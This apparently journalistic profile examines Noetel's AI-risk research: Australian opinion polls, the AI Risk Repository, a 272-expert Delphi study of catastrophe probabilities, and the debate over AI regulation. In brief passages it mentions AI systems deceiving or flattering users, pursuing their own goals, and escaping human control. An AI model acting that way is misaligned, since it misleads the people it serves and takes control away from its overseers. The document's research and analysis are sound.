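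The ratio also depends on the unit. On the superforecasters' numbers, an average person's risk of dying because of AI is about one in 13,500 a year, equal to the risk of taking some 2,200 flights. For someone who flies twice a year, AI would be about 1,100 times as dangerous as flying. That ratio is still enormous, but it is smaller than the figure of 4,000, which compares total deaths across a world in which most people rarely fly.

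The broad conclusion is much more robust than the multiplier. For AI to be as safe as aviation on this measure, the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 would have to be around one in 185,000, with the chance of extinction proportionally lower. Few people who take the danger seriously would put it that low. But the article opens by misleadingly calling this the risk that Australians "currently face". A reader could think AI is already killing people at this rate, when the figure is the average risk over 75 years from a disaster that the forecasters themselves think most likely won't happen.

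### What other pollsters found

On the general question of AI's benefits and harms, other polls find Australians no calmer than SARA did, which suggests that SARA's panel and questions didn't produce unusual alarm. The Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank, asks people whether AI's potential benefits or its potential risks to society are greater. Its *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 64% chose the risks and 34% the benefits. In 2024 the split was 52% to 45%, somewhat more pessimistic than the even split that Noetel's team found that year.

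According to Property Update, the 2026 poll surveyed 2,013 people from 2 to 15 March. A 12-point rise in a sample of that size is far too large to be chance. Charles Lyons-Jones, who oversees the poll, writes that the trend holds across age, education and income groups. Xinhua's *Majority of Australians believe AI risks outweigh benefits* (2026) reported that the figure was 65% by November, which is effectively no change.

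In *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), by the campaign group SafeAI, 46% said that the risks outweigh the benefits, 18 points fewer than in Lowy's March poll. The fieldwork took place from 20 to 28 January, according to Calabrese (2026), in *Australians support AI innovation, but safety must come first*. Opinion is unlikely to have moved that far by mid-March. Differences in wording, the answers offered or the samples better explain the gap. In Lowy's poll, 98% of participants chose one of its two answers.

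The wording of survey questions matters most when they ask about extinction. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) describes a text-message survey of 3,543 adults on 2–4 October 2025. The survey asked whether AI "presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades", and 25% said yes, up from 20% in 2023. In SARA 2024, about a third of respondents thought extinction was at least moderately likely.

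The two results are closer than they look, because SARA's question covered 50 years and offered a graded scale, while Roy Morgan's covered 20 years and asked for a yes or no. Taken literally, Roy Morgan's question should have drawn more agreement, since even a tiny chance is "a risk", but three-quarters of respondents said no. Most people probably took it to ask whether the danger is serious, and on that reading a clear majority of Australians do not expect AI to wipe out humanity within 20 years.

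Demographic weighting can't explain much of the difference either. In the Roy Morgan survey, 26% of men and 24% of women said yes, so even an all-male sample would have been off by only about one percentage point.

Roy Morgan also guarded against people's tendency to agree with whatever a pollster says. Half the sample saw the statement that AI creates more problems than it solves, and the other half saw the reverse. Across both halves, 65% took the negative view. The same tendency could have raised the 80% in SARA who agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority, though hardly enough to remove the majority.

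People can also agree that a danger deserves priority without doing anything about it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, wanted to know which messages would lead people to sign a petition or contact a politician. They tested 18 messages on six themes with 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, participants picked the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best on average, and those about children also scored highly. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups.

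This method ranks messages against one another, so the extinction messages may have moved some people even though they came last. The participants were also American, and the researchers were looking for ways to mobilise the public, not measuring what people believe. Still, the result fits with their earlier survey of five countries, where people ranked AI as a lesser problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. People can sincerely tell a pollster that preventing extinction should be a global priority, yet rarely think about it.

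SARA 2024 contained a hint of the same thing. Australians most often chose preventing "dangerous and catastrophic outcomes" as a priority for government. Fewer chose preventing human extinction, which was a separate option.

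## Cataloguing AI risks, polling experts and advising governments, 2024 to 2026

The 2024 survey gave Australians a list of 14 bad outcomes that AI might cause. Researchers had dozens of competing lists, which often used the same word for different dangers. "Privacy", for example, could mean that a chatbot leaks personal details from its training data or that a government uses AI to watch people. In April 2024, two months after the survey closed, Noetel and his colleagues began collecting these lists in what became the AI Risk Repository.

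### How the team built the Repository

The Repository is a meta-review like the group's earlier ones, but it collects classifications of risk instead of systematic reviews. To qualify, a document had to propose its own classification of AI risks across more than one industry and place. Papers only about hospitals or only about biased decisions did not qualify.

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, report that their searches and the experts they consulted produced 17,288 records. They screened 7,945 of these using software that learned from their decisions and showed them the most promising records first. They stopped after 50 irrelevant records in a row, once they had also met some other conditions. This method saves a lot of work but can miss relevant records. The team had picked four key papers that the search ought to find, and the software ranked one of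 them several thousand places down the list. After the screeners switched to a different model, that paper appeared within the first two records.

They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Only 21 of those came from the database search. Another 13 came from following citations and nine from experts. Further consultation has since added 31 more. The Repository therefore depends heavily on personal recommendations and is more likely to miss frameworks that the team's contacts don't know. It also leaves out anything not in English.

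Team members copied each risk into the database in its original wording. They worked alone, a looser standard than in the review of video teaching, where two people extracted the data independently.

They sorted the risks by trying to fit each one into an existing classification, changing the categories where risks did not fit, and repeating the process. They ended up with two classifications, because broad causes such as "humans create dangerous AI by mistake" did not fit in the same scheme as specific hazards such as poor training data. The causal classification records whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is an expected result of pursuing a goal, and whether it happens before or after the system's release. The other divides risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains.

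When a chatbot answers an innocent question with hate speech, the cause is the AI, the harm is unintentional, and it happens after release. The subdomain is "exposure to toxic content", within the domain of discrimination and toxicity. The risk that engineers train a model on hateful text has a human cause and arises before release, but it belongs to the same domain.

At launch on 14 August 2024, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, counted 777 risks. The database has more than doubled since:

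| Date | Frameworks | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 43 | 777 |
| March 2025 | 65 | 1,612 |
| December 2025 | 74 | 1,725 |

Many of these entries overlap, since a risk that ten frameworks list appears ten times, and a general entry such as "privacy risks" counts alongside a specific one about leaked data. The coverage figures are more informative. The average framework covers eight of the 24 subdomains, and none covers more than 20. Only 7% of frameworks include risks from AI systems interacting with one another. A company that checks its products against a single framework will probably overlook most kinds of risk.

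In the 2026 version, published in the journal Patterns, Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether outsiders would sort new risks the same way. Slattery is the first author, Saeri the second and Noetel the fifth of ten. Saeri also directs the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the wider programme that includes the Repository. Author order is only rough evidence, but it suggests that Noetel contributed to a project that Slattery and Saeri led.

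### What 272 experts thought of the 24 risks

To decide where to start, governments need to know how likely and how severe each risk is, which the catalogue doesn't cover. The team therefore ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey anonymously over several rounds, see a summary of one another's answers and may revise their own. Anonymity keeps well-known experts from swaying the others, and sharing reasons can clear up disagreements caused by misread definitions.

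*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 272 experts in 37 countries. Noetel had a larger role in this paper than in the Repository. He worked on method and analysis, wrote the original draft and is the corresponding author.

The experts gave their first answers in September 2025. In October and November they saw charts of the panel's ratings, along with other members' reasons, and could change their answers. A total of 214 experts completed all three rounds. They rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

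For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Suppose someone gives the levels 5, 10, 35, 30 and 20 points. That is a 20% chance of catastrophe. With the levels numbered from 1 to 5, the expected severity is

0.05 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 + 0.35 × 3 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.20 × 5 = 3.5

Experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations add no further safeguards against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The team kept the second description short to avoid steering the experts, so they may have imagined quite different policies.

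Under business as usual, the panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophe within five years was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%. Only three of them are among the five risks that the panel rated most severe under business as usual, which this table lists:

| Risk | Severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% confidence interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
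|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" overlaps with it, and covers what AI systems can do, such as deceive people or design weapons, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or the system's own goals. "Competitive dynamics" means a race between companies or countries that leads them to release unsafe systems.

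The other two risks that stayed above 10% were environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). Panellists expected safeguards to make less difference to these than to dangerous capabilities or weapons. One wrote that inequality is "deeply entrenched in economic and social systems".

The panel also rated who is exposed to each risk and who should deal with it. Users and the wider public scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for vulnerability on nearly every risk, but the public scored only 2 or 3 for responsibility on most of them. Governments, regulators and developers of general-purpose AI scored 4 or 5 for responsibility. The panel considered information, finance and national security the most vulnerable sectors. Saeri and colleagues see a problem of incentives, since a developer that slows down to make its system safer bears the cost while society gets most of the benefit. This economic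 argument is reasonable, but the panel's ratings don't test it.

### What a 10% chance of catastrophe means

A harm counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion US dollars in losses, or comparable intangible damage, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. These thresholds are very different in scale. Hurricane Katrina killed fewer than 2,000 people but did more than 100 billion dollars of damage. A wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks that cost as much would count as catastrophic even if nobody died. The published percentages don't show which kind of harm the experts had in mind.

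Large financial losses are also the easiest of these outcomes to imagine. The team first set the threshold at 10 billion dollars, then raised it because some risks were already estimated to cause more damage than that each year. If such losses add up over five years, they would be halfway to the new threshold.

In the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), Noetel gives all three criteria, joined by "or", though many readers will remember only the million deaths. He also lists governance failure among the experts' top priorities, but it is not among the five risks they rated most severe or the five they most often chose as a top-three concern.

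The 18 probabilities can't simply be combined. If each risk had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and all were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If a single event would set off all 18, that chance would be 10%. The team did not ask the experts for a combined figure.

Experts gave even the lowest-rated of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe with mitigations in place. One of the 24 is that AI systems work less well for some groups of people. It is hard to see how that could kill a million people by 2030, so experts may have been thinking of damage to civil rights. The format may also have inflated the low estimates, because people who divide points among five boxes tend to put a few in each. The exact ranking is also unreliable, since the top five risks differ by only 0.05 on a five-point scale. The study is better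 evidence of which broad group of risks worries experts most.

The team invited 826 people by email or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 took part. About four in ten panel members instead came through professional networks or put themselves forward on a public form. All participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. People who choose to work on AI risk, and then volunteer for a survey about it, are probably more worried than most AI experts. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this and note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

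The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but the team says the bank did not influence the data, analysis or reporting. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Burnham quotes Slattery as cautioning, "We're not saying these things are definitely going to happen."

### A calmer picture from AI researchers

A much larger survey found a less extreme outlook. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 4,260 people who had recently written papers on AI. About 87% thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and only 9% thought the risks were greater. Asked for their biggest worry, 3% named existential risk. More people named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or jobs (7%).

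O'Donovan and colleagues criticise surveys that ask researchers for the probability of a disaster, because they think such questions hide how uncertain researchers are and how much their opinions vary. The Delphi format partly addresses this criticism, since each expert could show uncertainty by spreading points across the levels. But averaging the experts' answers still hides the differences between them, and the panel disagreed sharply about how many points to give to catastrophe.

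The results conflict less than they seem to. A researcher could worry most about malicious use, expect AI to do more good than harm, and still see a 10% chance of a cyberattack that costs 100 billion dollars. Asking people for their single greatest worry also doesn't measure how likely they think the other dangers are.

Only about 5% of the people invited to the larger survey completed it, in June and July 2024, more than a year before the Delphi study. AI has advanced a great deal since then, and opinions may have changed. Even so, its respondents work across the whole field, so it is the better guide to what AI researchers in general think. The Delphi panel is more useful for comparing particular risks, because O'Donovan and colleagues did not ask how severe each one might be.

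### Noetel's case for regulation

On his university profile, Noetel names four priority risks: sudden loss of control over AI, gradual disempowerment as people delegate decisions to it, concentration of power, and misuse by rogue actors. The Delphi panel also ranked concentration of power and misuse near the top. But it put the chance of catastrophe from AI that pursues its own goals at about 17% under business as usual and 9% with mitigations, lower than for several other risks, so Noetel's list seems to reflect his own judgement as well as the panel's.

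Noetel wants Australia to have rules specific to AI. In January 2026, he called for mandatory safety testing of the most advanced systems, independent audits, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. He pointed out that aviation, nuclear power and medicines each have their own rules, and argued that consumer law does not cover the risks from autonomous systems that pursue goals.

He was answering the Productivity Commission, the Australian government's independent economic adviser, which had argued that AI-specific regulation should be a last resort. It reasoned that privacy, consumer protection and anti-discrimination laws already apply to much of what AI does, and that badly designed new rules could slow innovation and productivity growth. In 2025 it advised the government to pause its plans for mandatory guardrails until it had checked existing laws for gaps.

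This argument is strong for familiar harms. A bank that refuses loans unfairly can break the law whether a clerk or a computer makes the decision, and a second law for computers might add only paperwork. The argument is weaker for disasters, because suing a company afterwards does little good if a million people are dead. "Last resort" also allows new rules where existing law falls short, so the disagreement is about whether existing law is enough.

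Noetel's claim about autonomous systems addresses that point directly. His survey evidence that Australians distrust AI companies does not, since people can want a rule that doesn't work. The Delphi study doesn't settle it either, because the team asked how bad each risk was and who should act, but not which measures would work or what they would cost.

Noetel's position on treaties is less explicit. In the university's announcement of the Delphi results, Slattery, not Noetel, said that "laws, treaties and other collective-action mechanisms may become necessary". The paper that Noetel drafted makes a milder case for international coordination. The team explains why in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*: if one country restricts AI with dangerous capabilities and others don't, the whole world may still be in danger.

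So far, Australian policy has been closer to the Commission's advice than to Noetel's. The government proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI in September 2024, but its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied on existing laws instead. The government did adopt one idea that Noetel supports, an AI Safety Institute to test and monitor advanced systems, and planned to open it in early 2026.

The team's work has nevertheless reached officials. According to Noetel, the guardrails proposal and the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment written for governments, cite the Repository. He also says he has briefed Australian federal departments and parliamentarians, and ministries in Indonesia and Taiwan. These citations and briefings show that officials had access to the work, but they don't show that it changed any decisions.

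### Current projects and grants

The team's next large project is the AI Risk Index, which will compare what experts recommend with what AI developers, other companies and governing bodies do about the risks. It could fill some of the gaps in the Delphi study because it covers responses as well as dangers. Noetel advises on its methods and strategy. His share of the funding comes from MIT and runs from 2024 to 2027, according to the University of Queensland's *AI Risk Index*. A separate research donation supports his work on the AI Risk Initiative from 2026 to 2028.

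The wider MIT team is also classifying the rules themselves. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) describes a joint project that has sorted more than 1,000 AI governance documents by the risks, industries and stages of development they cover. (CSET is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University.)

At Queensland, Noetel is recruiting doctoral students to grade the safety policies of leading AI companies against California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Other projects involve tracking dangerous capabilities in new models and asking the public how much risk it would accept. One of his current students is working on "red lines", the levels of AI risk that the public and experts consider intolerable, and another on how to communicate with the public about AI. He is also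 an associate adviser on two theses about how AI systems deceive or flatter their users.
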